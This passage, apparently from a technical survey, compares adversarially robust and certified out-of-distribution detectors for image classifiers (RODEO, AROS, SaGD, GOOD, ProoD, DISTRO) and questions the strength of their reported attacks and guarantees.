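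The same comparison gives ALOE 97.8% on clean inputs and 5.0% under attack, and ATOM 82.7% and 24.4%. The 2022 retest had similar figures with the methods swapped, at 84.3% and 28.7% for ALOE and 98.3% and 6.7% for ATOM. With CIFAR-100 as inliers, the two studies agree on which method gets which pattern of results, so the CIFAR-10 entries for ALOE and ATOM in *RODEO* are probably swapped.

A test that changes only the training outliers is more informative about the generation step. It takes each class of a dataset in turn as the inliers, treats the other classes as outliers, and averages the results. Each cell gives AUROC on clean images, then AUROC when both inliers and outliers are attacked.

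| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4% / 15.2% | 60.1% / 11.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% / 69.3% | 90.0% / 42.8% |
| Dream-OOD (text-to-image generator) | 58.2% / 24.7% | 80.5% / 51.4% |
| GOE (image generator without text) | 67.4% / 38.0% | 80.3% / 58.3% |
| RODEO | 87.4% / 70.2% | 99.4% / 94.6% |

Under attack, RODEO's synthetic outliers beat real ImageNet photographs by less than a point on CIFAR-10 but by 52 points on handwritten digits. ImageNet is full of animals and vehicles, so it is already close to CIFAR-10, but it has little in common with digits. Synthetic outliers are worth generating when no suitable collection of real images exists, which is not the case for CIFAR-10. The other generators in the table did much worse than the photographs on CIFAR-10, so outliers don't work better simply because they are synthetic.

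### AROS: features that return to a resting point

Mirzaei Sadeghlou and Mathis take a different approach with AROS (adversarially robust OOD detection through stability). Instead of attacking outlier images in training, they add a layer meant to undo small disturbances of the features. The layer treats the features as the starting position $z(0) = f(x)$ of a moving point whose velocity depends only on where it is:

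$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z)$$

Here $h$ is a small trainable network, and the layer, called a neural ordinary differential equation, outputs the position $z(T)$ after a fixed time $T$. A point $z^*$ with $h(z^*) = 0$ is an equilibrium, where the motion stops. It is stable in Lyapunov's sense if points that start close enough stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it.

Near an equilibrium, a small displacement $u$ follows the linear equation $du/dt = Au$, where $A$ is the matrix of slopes of $h$. The displacement shrinks to zero if every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part. In one dimension with $A = -2$, a displacement shrinks to $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of its original size after one unit of time. Computing eigenvalues during training would be slow, so AROS uses a condition that guarantees negative real parts: each diagonal entry of $A$ is negative, and its absolute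 value is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

Training goes as follows:

1. Train a classifier on inliers attacked with ten steps of PGD, and remove its last layer to obtain the feature extractor $f$.
2. Fit one Gaussian to the features of each class. Sample from these Gaussians and keep only the points with very low likelihood, as artificial outlier features at the edge of the inliers.
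3. Train $h$ and a final two-class layer to separate the inlier features from the artificial ones. The final layer has orthogonal weights, which keep the two groups' equilibria apart. Its probability for "outlier", with the sign reversed, is the detection score.

The loss that enforces all this is

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} + \lVert h(z)\rVert_2 + 0.05\,e^{-\sum_i A_{ii}} + 0.05\,e^{\sum_i\left(-|A_{ii}| + \sum_{j\neq i}|A_{ij}|\right)}$$

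The cross-entropy $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ separates the groups, the norm of $h$ makes each training point nearly an equilibrium, and the last term rewards a dominant diagonal. The remaining term should make the diagonal negative, but its minus sign, presumably a misprint, rewards positive entries, which would drive points away from the equilibrium.

Even with the sign corrected, the theory doesn't guarantee robustness on images. Lyapunov's definition requires some neighbourhood of the equilibrium to be safe but doesn't specify its size. The argument doesn't show that the features stay inside that neighbourhood when the image changes by eight grey levels. The loss also encourages the stability condition at training points but doesn't prove that it holds at test points.

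The measured results are much better than any earlier method's. Mirzaei Sadeghlou and Mathis attacked both groups at 8/255, targeting each detector's score with 1,000 steps and ten random starts. The AUROC in the table is the mean over five outlier sets (CIFAR-100, SVHN, Places365, LSUN and iSUN), calculated here from their separate results. They report FPR95 for two of these sets. Each cell gives the clean figure, then the attacked one.

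| Detector | AUROC, five sets | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 96.1% / 3.1% | 24.0% / 96.4% | 12.7% / 93.1% |
| ALOE | 88.9% / 33.0% | 38.6% / 89.2% | 45.1% / 93.7% |
| ATD | 90.6% / 54.0% | 47.3% / 86.2% | 42.4% / 83.0% |
| RODEO | 90.3% / 62.0% | 42.9% / 81.3% | 49.6% / 75.4% |
| AROS | 90.3% / 82.7% | 39.3% / 45.2% | 15.5% / 27.0% |

Despite the progress from ALOE to RODEO, the FPR95 columns show that both ATD and RODEO still accept at least three quarters of the attacked outliers at a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, and only AROS rejects most of them.

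Removing one part of AROS at a time shows how much each contributes. These figures are for CIFAR-100 as outliers.

| Version | AUROC, clean | AUROC, both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone, without the stability terms | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Feature extractor trained without attacks | 90.1% | 56.7% |
| No orthogonal layer | 85.6% | 67.3% |
| No artificial outliers from low-likelihood regions | 85.3% | 76.5% |
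| Full AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| AROS with extra training data | 90.4% | 81.6% |

The stability terms matter most, as the theory suggests, but the result with an ordinary feature extractor is hard to explain. At 8/255, an attacker can usually move an ordinary network's features almost anywhere. If a truck's features land among those of the outliers, a stable system will carry them to the outliers' equilibrium, and the detector will still label the truck an outlier. Yet this version has a two-sided AUROC of 56.7%, compared with 2.9% for an ordinary extractor in ATD's ablation.

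One possible explanation is that the stability layer corrects larger disturbances than the argument above allows. Another is that it hides useful gradients from the attack. A layer that shrinks every disturbance by some factor also shrinks the gradient by the same factor. Small gradients alone don't stop PGD, but PGD fails when rounding errors or the numerical solution of the equation determine the gradients' signs.

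AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, lowered the full detector's AUROC from 80.1% to 78.9%, and an adaptive version lowered it to 76.4%. These results are evidence against severe gradient masking, but they also show that the attack with 1,000 steps and ten starts had missed more harmful perturbations. A stronger test would first attack a copy of the detector without the stability layer, then continue the attack on the full detector from the resulting images.

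### Sharpness-aware geometric defence

Li and colleagues do without training outliers of any kind. Their sharpness-aware geometric defence (SaGD) arranges the inliers' features so that each class forms a compact group, and rejects images whose features fall outside the groups. It combines two curved spaces. On a hypersphere, a loss pulls images of a class towards a common direction and pushes the classes' directions apart. In a hyperbolic space, where distances grow quickly towards the edge, another loss draws images of the same class together. The score is the negative distance from an image's features $z(x)$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour $z_{(k)}$ among the training images:

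$$S(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

Training uses inliers altered by Jitter, an attack on the classifier that rescales the logits and adds noise to its loss. Attacked images make the training loss change abruptly as the weights change, and this hampers training. SaGD counters the problem by looking for weights $\theta$ around which the loss $L$ is flat, that is, with a small value of

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta)$$

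Each update moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. SaGD uses a version of this method adapted to curved spaces.

Li and colleagues report FPR95 as well as AUROC on six outlier sets and under five attacks at 8/255. Each cell shows FPR95, then AUROC, both in percent.

| Test | ATOM | ATD | SaGD |
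|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23.57 / 88.22 | 27.46 / 94.15 | 22.46 / 95.77 |
| PGD | 66.14 / 72.56 | 57.04 / 79.63 | 28.69 / 94.70 |
| Jitter | 55.60 / 79.17 | 43.61 / 87.60 | 26.43 / 95.05 |
| FAB | 63.20 / 79.93 | 33.09 / 92.38 | 28.99 / 94.68 |
| FGSM | 55.08 / 80.36 | 37.56 / 90.70 | 37.19 / 92.99 |
| CW | 73.19 / 74.24 | 56.78 / 79.69 | 22.32 / 95.80 |

Taken at face value, SaGD is nearly immune. Several details suggest instead that the attacks aimed at something other than the detection score:

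- FGSM takes a single step, yet it does more damage to SaGD than ten steps of PGD at the same budget.
- Under CW, SaGD does slightly better than on clean images.
- When Li and colleagues trained the same network with PGD instead of Jitter, its FPR95 was 86.64% on clean images and 20.25% under FGSM. An attack on the score can't improve detection by 66 points.
- Undefended detectors also survive. The Mahalanobis score on an ordinary network keeps an AUROC of 73.58% under PGD at 8/255, while in the ALOE paper it had fallen to 5.9% at a quarter of that budget.

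The attacks come from TorchAttacks, a library of attacks on classifiers, and Li and colleagues do not say that they modified them to target the nearest-neighbour distance. The earlier comparison on OSAD showed that attacks that change a classifier's answer often leave its detection score nearly unchanged, so it is unclear how well these attacks test the detector. The same uncertainty applies to the further tests with AutoAttack, in which SaGD has an FPR95 of 32.18%.

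PGD can attack the distance directly. $S(x)$ has an ordinary gradient as long as the $k$-th neighbour stays the same, and PGD can look up the neighbour again at each step. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) instead trains a small network to predict a nearest-neighbour score and attacks the prediction. On photographs of industrial parts, this lowered the AUROC of the real score from above 75% to between 21% and 34%. Until someone runs a similar attack on SaGD, its figures show only how well it resists attacks on the classifier.

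The ablation still gives some information about that easier setting. Averaged over the clean test and the five attacks, FPR95 is 27.68% for the full method, 32.35% without the search for flat minima and 73.35% without adversarial training. Most of the protection therefore comes from adversarial training, and the search for flat minima lowers FPR95 by less than 5 points.

### The price on clean images

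ATD loses little detection performance on clean images. Its AUROC is 94.3%, against 97.1% for OpenGAN on features (the undefended design it builds on) and 99.5% for a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score. RODEO reaches 93.2%. *RODEO* acknowledges that its method performs worse on clean images than the best ordinary detectors and describes this as the usual trade-off with robustness.

AROS's loss of clean AUROC depends on the outlier dataset and the detector it is compared with. With CIFAR-100 as outliers, its clean AUROC of 88.2% is close to the 87.9% of MSP and the 88.5% of Mahalanobis on an ordinary network. With house numbers as outliers, it reaches 93.0%, against 91.8% for MSP and 99.1% for Mahalanobis. SaGD loses 0.3 points of AUROC relative to the same network without its defence.

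Classification accuracy has received less attention than detection. ATD uses its HAT classifier to label images, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that classifier's accuracy only on attacked images. It was 84.7% when the attack targeted the detector. Accuracy on clean images is presumably somewhat higher, but ordinary networks reach about 94%, so switching to ATD probably adds more wrong labels than missed outliers. RODEO and AROS also build on adversarially trained classifiers and should lose a similar amount of accuracy, but their main comparisons cover only detection.

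ROSS, the smoothing detector that Stoica and colleagues proposed in 2026, leaves the classifier unchanged and needs neither attacked images nor outliers in training. With GEN as its base score, though, its AUROC at 8/255 is 27 points below ATD's when inliers are attacked and 32 points below when outliers are attacked. It is also lower than that of HAT with OpenMax. The outlier sets differ, but the gap to ATD is probably too large for that to explain it.

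### Who has repeated the measurements

The tests of ATD, RODEO and AROS all attack the whole detector, but there is less independent confirmation of their results. *RODEO* shares three authors with the ATD paper, and its first author also led the work on AROS. The results from these overlapping groups are consistent. With CIFAR-100 as outliers, ATD's two-sided AUROC was 38.0% in the original paper and 37.1% in the test by Mirzaei Sadeghlou and Mathis, who used ten times as many steps and ten times as many starts. This agreement is good evidence that the original attack on ATD was strong enough.

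However, some of the agreement may come from copying. For ALOE and ATD on LSUN and iSUN, the AROS paper reports the same figures with CIFAR-10 inliers as with CIFAR-100 inliers, to the last decimal. The CIFAR-10 values closely match the 2022 results, so the error is probably in the CIFAR-100 rows.

The gap between ATD and RODEO varies between tests. They are level in the RODEO paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, but RODEO leads by 8 points on the five sets in the AROS paper. With CIFAR-100 alone as outliers, they are nearly level, at 37.1% and 37.8%.

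Li and colleagues independently tested ATD and ATOM, but with attacks that were evidently weaker. Under PGD on both groups, they measured an AUROC of 72.56% for ATOM, compared with 6.7% in the 2022 retest. For ATD they measured 79.63% on average, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues, who designed it, had never measured more than 69.0% on any of the four outlier sets that the two studies share. Because Li and colleagues' results for ATD are better than its designers' own, they confirm very little about its worst case.

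Their comparison includes neither RODEO nor AROS. Testing with an independent attack matters most for AROS, because its two-sided AUROC is 21 points above RODEO's and the ablation with an ordinary feature extractor does not show how much of that lead a better attack would remove.

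## Certified upper bounds on the false positive rate

A better attack could raise any error rate measured with an attack, so AROS's lead over RODEO might not hold. A certificate gives an upper bound on the error rate. It proves that no change within the budget can raise an outlier's score above some value $\overline S(x)$. If $\overline S(x)\le\gamma$, the detector rejects every allowed version of that outlier, including those no attack has tried.

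The share of test outliers without such a proof is the guaranteed FPR. The true worst case lies between the attacked and the guaranteed figures:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{attacked}}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\text{FPR}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\text{FPR}_{\text{guaranteed}}(\varepsilon)$$

Suppose that an attack gets 40% of the outliers accepted and the certificate covers another 35%. The worst-case FPR on these images is then between 40% and 65%, because neither the attack nor the proof succeeded on the remaining 25%. For AUROC, the guaranteed figure is a lower bound on the worst case and the attacked figure is an upper bound. A detector without a certificate has a guaranteed FPR of 100% and a guaranteed AUROC of 0% only because nobody has proved a better bound.

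### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) sends a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Each pixel starts with the range from $x_i-\varepsilon$ to $x_i+\varepsilon$, clipped to valid pixel values. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, followed by a ReLU, the upper and lower limits of the outputs are

$$\overline z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_+\overline x + W_-\underline x + b\big), \qquad \underline z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_+\underline x + W_-\overline x + b\big)$$

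$W_+$ keeps the positive weights and sets the others to zero, and $W_-$ does the same for the negative weights. A positive weight contributes most when its input is highest, and a negative weight when its input is lowest.

Suppose an outlier has two pixels, $x = (0.6, 0.4)$, and the perturbation budget is 0.1. The layer has two outputs, $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.9)$.

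| Quantity | At the original image | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - 0.9$ | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| $h_1$ | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| $h_2$ | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Let the three logits be $f_1 = 4h_1$, $f_2 = 4h_2$ and $f_3 = 0$. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so a bound on the confidence needs an upper limit on each class's lead over the others. Class 1 leads class 2 by at most $4(0.4) - 4(0.0) = 1.6$, and it leads class 3 by at most 1.6 as well. Hence

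$$F_1 \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.6} + e^{-1.6}} \approx 71.2\%$$

The same calculation gives 62.4% for class 2 and 33.3% for class 3, so the top probability cannot exceed 71.2% for any perturbation within the budget. The top probability on the original image is 47.2%.

The true maximum is 66.5%, at $x = (0.7, 0.3)$. IBP overshoots because it treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they could vary independently. Its bound combines $h_1 = 0.4$ with $h_2 = 0$, but $h_1$ reaches 0.4 only at the point where $h_2$ is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.75, the certificate proves that the detector rejects the image. With a threshold of 0.60, an attack gets it accepted. At 0.70, neither method can determine whether the detector is safe, although it is.

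These overestimates build up from layer to layer. In an ordinarily trained deep network, the ranges become so wide that the bound is useless. The bound is useful only if the network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow.

### GOOD: training on the bound

GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection) does this by putting the bound into the training loss. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use IBP to find $m(x)$, the highest upper limit on any class's lead over any other, and give each auxiliary outlier the loss

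$$\log\left(\frac{m(x)^2}{2} + 1\right)$$

In the example, $m$ is 1.6 and the loss is 0.82. Early in training, $m$ can be orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, and the logarithm keeps it from dominating the total loss. The loss on inliers is still the ordinary classification loss on clean images. The budget and the weight of the outlier loss increase gradually during training, because IBP training otherwise tends to become unstable.

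The auxiliary outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so some show CIFAR-10 classes. Enforcing low confidence around those images would also lower confidence on real inliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore sort the 128 outliers in each batch by guaranteed loss. They apply the loss above to the share $q$ with the lowest values, and the same loss with a perturbation budget of zero to the rest. GOOD₈₀ uses a $q$ of 80%.

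Their results for CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as outliers and a budget of 0.01, show the trade-off:

| Share $q$ | Accuracy | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
| 80% | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| 100% | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

At 100%, the attack and the certificate bound the worst-case AUROC to within half a point, but the detector loses 23 points on clean images. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider 80% the best compromise. For one chimpanzee image, GOOD₈₀ guarantees a confidence below 22.7% in every class under any perturbation within the budget, while a network with ordinary outlier exposure becomes overconfident when attacked with the same budget.

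The accuracy of 90.1% equals that of the same network after ordinary training. Training with IBP to certify the *classification of inliers* gives a much lower accuracy, 71.2% at a budget of 2/255. However, IBP restricts GOOD to a fairly shallow network, whereas a standard ResNet-18 reaches 95% accuracy.

### ProoD: a separate network for the proof

The same three researchers removed most of that loss a year later. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, give the proof to a small second network. This discriminator outputs $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, an estimated probability that the image is an inlier. An ordinary classifier supplies the ten class probabilities $F_y(x)$, and ProoD (provable out-of-distribution detector) combines them:

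$$P_y(x) = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,F_y(x) + \tfrac{1}{10}\big(1 - p_{\text{in}}(x)\big)$$

The detection score is the largest $P_y(x)$. No $F_y$ can exceed 1, so

$$\max_{\delta}\max_y P_y(x+\delta) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{9}{10}\max_{\delta} p_{\text{in}}(x+\delta)$$

Applying IBP to the discriminator bounds the right-hand side. If the resulting upper bound on $p_{\text{in}}$ is 0.3, the score cannot exceed 0.37, even if the attacker makes the classifier completely certain of a class.

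The formula preserves the classifier's accuracy because it multiplies all ten class probabilities by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each, so the class with the highest probability stays the same. The classifier can be any network because it doesn't need its own certificate. With a ResNet-18, ProoD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94.99%, compared with 95.01% after ordinary training.

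The discriminator has five layers. Its training loss, with $g$ as its logit and $\overline g$ as the IBP limit at a budget of 0.01, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{inliers}}\log\big(1+e^{-g(x)}\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{auxiliary}}\log\big(1+e^{\overline g(x')}\big)$$

The two terms have equal weight, as if half of all images were outliers under the worst possible attack. The discriminator therefore tends to give low values even to inliers. To correct for this, Meinke and colleagues add 3 to its logit, which multiplies the odds of "inlier" by about 20. They then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with outlier exposure, applied to the combined output $P_y$.

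Meinke and colleagues also force the weights of the discriminator's last layer to be negative. This layer's inputs come from a ReLU and can't be negative, so if they grow without limit, $g$ falls without limit and every $P_y$ approaches 10%. Hein and colleagues proved that ordinary ReLU networks become increasingly confident far from the training data. ProoD avoids this under a mild condition, which held wherever Meinke and colleagues checked it.

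### Clean, attacked and guaranteed rates at a budget of 0.01

Meinke and colleagues measured FPR95 on four outlier sets. Each cell below gives the clean, attacked and guaranteed FPR95 in percent. The attack perturbs only outliers, so recalibrating the threshold leaves it unchanged. Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET and ATOM at this budget with ProoD's classifier architecture and auxiliary images, and retrained GOOD with the same images.

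| Detector | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Classrooms | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.01% | 56.3 / 100 / 100 | 40.7 / 100 / 100 | 46.7 / 100 / 100 | 10.6 / 100 / 100 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 52.2 / 99.9 / 100 | 15.4 / 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 99.0 / 100 | 0.0 / 99.0 / 100 |
| ACET | 93.43% | 65.4 / 99.5 / 100 | 3.0 / 99.8 / 100 | 62.7 / 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 89.0 / 100 |
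| ATOM | 93.63% | 73.4 / 98.8 / 100 | 33.9 / 100 / 100 | 85.3 / 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 86.1 / 100 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 87.39% | 65.1 / 84.8 / 100 | 26.8 / 48.8 / 100 | 6.0 / 24.7 / 100 | 19.6 / 52.8 / 100 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 86.96% | 84.8 / 99.3 / 100 | 87.9 / 99.7 / 100 | 66.0 / 99.0 / 100 | 68.6 / 98.2 / 100 |
| ProoD | 94.99% | 48.0 / 99.7 / 99.9 | 9.1 / 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 98.7 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 / 100 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 83.9 / 87.2 / 87.5 | 76.9 / 84.2 / 84.9 | 76.7 / 84.7 / 85.3 | 96.6 / 98.4 / 98.4 |

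No complete classifier in the table has a useful guarantee at the usual threshold. A tighter method of proof could barely improve ProoD's guarantee, because the attack gets at least 98.7% of the outliers accepted. But GOOD₈₀'s worst-case FPR on classrooms could be anywhere from 24.7% to 100%, so a tighter method might show that it is much more robust than IBP can establish.

Only the discriminator used on its own has a guaranteed FPR clearly below 95%, the rate for a random detector. Its FPR under attack is within one percentage point of the guaranteed upper bound, so its worst-case FPR is known almost exactly. However, it accepts more than three quarters of outliers even without an attack.

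ProoD's AUROC guarantees look better. At the same budget they are 46.1% on CIFAR-100, 53.3% on house numbers, 58.3% on classrooms and 38.2% on smooth noise. The guaranteed AUROC can exceed 50% even when the FPR bound is 100%. Suppose the discriminator's proven limit for an outlier is 0.5 before the shift of 3. The shift raises the limit to 0.953, and the outlier's score could then be as high as 0.957. An inlier with a $p_{\text{in}}$ of 0.99 scores only 0.79 if the classifier is 80% sure of its class. If more than 5% of inliers score below 0.957, the threshold lies below the outlier's limit, so the certificate can't rule out a false positive. The guaranteed AUROC still counts every inlier that scores above 0.957 as correctly ranked above this outlier.

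Meinke and colleagues write that non-trivial bounds on the adversarial FPR are "beyond all current methods". The "almost for free" in their title therefore applies to the AUROC guarantee, which is of almost no use to an operator who needs to accept 95% of inliers.

### What the stronger attack did to ATOM

The attack used for these figures is much more thorough than the one in the ATOM paper. It combines 500 steps of adaptive PGD from five random starts, a 200-step attack from seven other starting points, and a gradient-free search with 5,000 queries. Varied starting points matter because a network trained to have low confidence around outliers can have gradients of exactly zero there.

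Meinke and colleagues also ran the same test on the ATOM and ACET networks published by Chen and colleagues, which were trained at 8/255. At a budget of 0.01, less than a third as large, ATOM's AUROC was 14.4% on CIFAR-100, 8.6% on house numbers and 40.0% on classrooms. The ATOM paper had reported an average of 88.94% at 8/255. ACET's published CIFAR-10 network scored between 80.5% and 98.3%, which reverses the ATOM paper's ranking of the two methods.

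The outlier sets overlap only partly, but this can't explain such a large drop under a weaker attacker. The low false positive rate Chen and colleagues measured for ATOM, 20.55% at 8/255, was probably due largely to an attack that searched too little. A certificate can't fail this way if the proof and code are correct. ACET did much worse when Meinke and colleagues retrained it, and they report that both methods sometimes produce almost no robustness.

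### The test at 8/255

Meinke and colleagues then raised the test budget to 8/255 without retraining anything. They report AUROC for this test, but not FPR95. With house numbers as outliers:

| Detector | Clean | Attacked, 0.01 | Guaranteed, 0.01 | Attacked, 8/255 | Guaranteed, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
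| ACET | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 74.3% | 38.6% |
| ProoD | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% | 50.8% | 46.9% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% | 57.1% | 52.5% |

Tripling the perturbation budget lowers the guarantees surprisingly little, though ProoD's were already near chance level at the smaller budget. On the other three sets, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC at 8/255 is 39.2% for CIFAR-100, 50.2% for classrooms and 30.4% for smooth noise.

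The missing worst-case false positive rates at 8/255 can't be lower than the rates measured under attack at 0.01. ProoD's worst-case FPR95 at 8/255 is therefore at least 98.7% on each of the four sets, and GOOD₈₀'s is at least 24.7% on classrooms and 84.8% on CIFAR-100.

### Attacked inliers remain outside the guarantee

GOOD and ProoD bound how high an attack can push an outlier's score, but not how low it can push an inlier's, so the FNR under attack could be 100% without contradicting any figure above. This was deliberate. Meinke and colleagues argue that robustness on inliers reduces accuracy, and that some small changes make an inlier so atypical that a detector should perhaps reject it.

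ProoD's formula can't supply the missing bound either. Its upper bound works because no class probability exceeds 1. The matching fact for a lower bound is that the top class always has at least 10%, and this gives

$$\max_y P_y(x) \ge \tfrac{1}{10}p_{\text{in}}(x) + \tfrac{1}{10}\big(1-p_{\text{in}}(x)\big) = \tfrac{1}{10}$$

whatever the discriminator does. A bound on the FNR would need a certificate for the classifier itself, which ProoD was designed to avoid.

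Randomized smoothing can bound both sides. The method replaces a score between 0 and 1 with its average over many noisy copies of the image, $\hat S(x)$. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in limits on how fast their outputs can change, gives a result that amounts to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x)) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right) \le \hat S(x+\delta) \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x)) + \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

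where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The left side protects inliers and the right side limits outliers, with no restriction on the network. In practice the detector can only estimate $\hat S$ from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) explains for classifiers.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a change of one grey level in every value (a Euclidean length of 0.217), an inlier with a smoothed score of 0.95 can't fall below 0.78, and an outlier at 0.30 can't rise above 0.64. A threshold of 0.70 would therefore provably classify both correctly. At eight grey levels, the inlier's lower limit is practically zero. More noise would tighten the bounds but also destroy much of the picture.

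### DISTRO: a denoiser in front of ProoD

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) try to protect inliers in another way with DISTRO, described in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. DISTRO keeps ProoD's discriminator, but its classifier branch adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes the noise with one step of a diffusion model, and classifies the result. *Beyond Classification* (2025) studies the same three steps on other tasks.

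DISTRO's discriminator still receives the original image, so ProoD's certificate carries over almost unchanged. Averaged over eight outlier sets at a budget of 0.01, the guaranteed AUROC is 59.53% for DISTRO and 59.56% for ProoD, and both have a guaranteed FPR95 of 100%. Under attack, DISTRO's FPR95 is much lower than ProoD's, at 34.56% compared with 86.49%.

That improvement is uncertain, because the attack on outliers uses the settings from the ProoD paper, whose detector has no random noise. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that noise makes standard attacks much less effective. The gap between DISTRO and ProoD also shrank from 52 points to 11 when they retrained the methods on one architecture with the same auxiliary images. DISTRO then had an FPR95 of 67.59% under attack, worse than ACET's 50.29% and ATOM's 51.56%.

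The denoiser helps the classifier on attacked inliers. Under AutoAttack, DISTRO's accuracy is 73.34% at 2/255 and 27.14% at 8/255, while ProoD's is 2.69% and 0.00%. ATOM's accuracy is zero at both budgets. Franco and colleagues attribute this to ATOM's outlier class, which any slight change to an inlier activates, so that ATOM rejects the attacked inliers. This is consistent with the weakness that Azizmalayeri and colleagues found. However, these attacks target the label and do not bound DISTRO's FNR.

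Franco and colleagues also propose a certificate for changes of limited Euclidean length, which works with any classifier. If the smoothed top probability $p$ exceeds one half, then within a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ the top probability stays below

$$p + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The theorem is correct but gives little information about detection. The bound exceeds 100% once $p$ passes about 66%. The radius also differs from image to image, so the results don't correspond to any fixed perturbation budget. With the paper's noise level of 0.12 and 10,000 samples, the largest certifiable L2 radius is about 0.38, which is too small to cover a change of 0.01 in every pixel value (an L2 norm of 0.55).

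The way they turn the theorem into a "guaranteed" AUROC is a bigger problem. They use this upper bound for inliers too, although an attacker would lower an inlier's score. They also give a score of 0 to every image they can't certify, so an uncertified outlier counts as detected. This may be why ATOM, which has no certificate and fails on attacked inliers, gets a "guaranteed" AUROC of 97.15% for Euclidean perturbations. DISTRO's main reported gain of about 13% is an average over many different measures, including these.

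For their retrained ATOM network, they report a guaranteed FPR95 of 0.00% under bounded pixel changes and an attacked FPR95 of 51.56%. The guaranteed figure is an upper bound and the attacked figure is a lower bound on the same quantity, so at least one of them must be wrong. Their other table gives ATOM a guaranteed FPR95 of 100%, as expected without a certificate.

The original GOOD₈₀ network has a reported guaranteed FPR95 of 72.45%, apparently lower than any in the ProoD comparison. But this is an average over eight outlier sets, two of which are pure noise. A guaranteed rate of 0% on the noise and 100% on the photographs would average 75%.

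### Certified detection in 2026

Two newer certificates concern different errors. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) guarantees that a detector refuses every adversarial example within a Euclidean budget, but the detector also refuses some clean images. This protects against wrong labels, but it doesn't limit the FNR and may raise it, because refusing an attacked truck is a false negative if the truck still counts as an inlier.

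*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep learning from the images they receive, which lets an attacker feed them misleading outliers. Its certificates limit how many of these outliers the detector learns from and how often it rejects inliers. The paper seems to treat outliers as the positive class, so its "FPR" is the false negative rate in this report. In a test, the attacker moved each outlier's features towards those of the nearest inlier. The average share of rejected inliers stayed between 4.5% and 5.8%, as certified, but the share of outliers caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%, so the guarantee on one error rate did not limit the other.

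### Can certified detectors compete at 8/255?

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that certified defences can't match adversarially trained ones at 8/255, because certified training must also produce provable bounds instead of focusing only on resisting attacks. ProoD's measured results are indeed worse, with an AUROC at 8/255 between 41.0% and 52.7% on the three sets of photographs, compared with 86.2% for their own ATD when the attacker perturbs only outliers. The outlier sets differ, but not enough to account for the gap. A tighter proof would hardly help, because ProoD's AUROC under attack is less than 4 points above its guaranteed AUROC. Meinke and colleagues tried ten architectures and found that a larger discriminator didn't help either.

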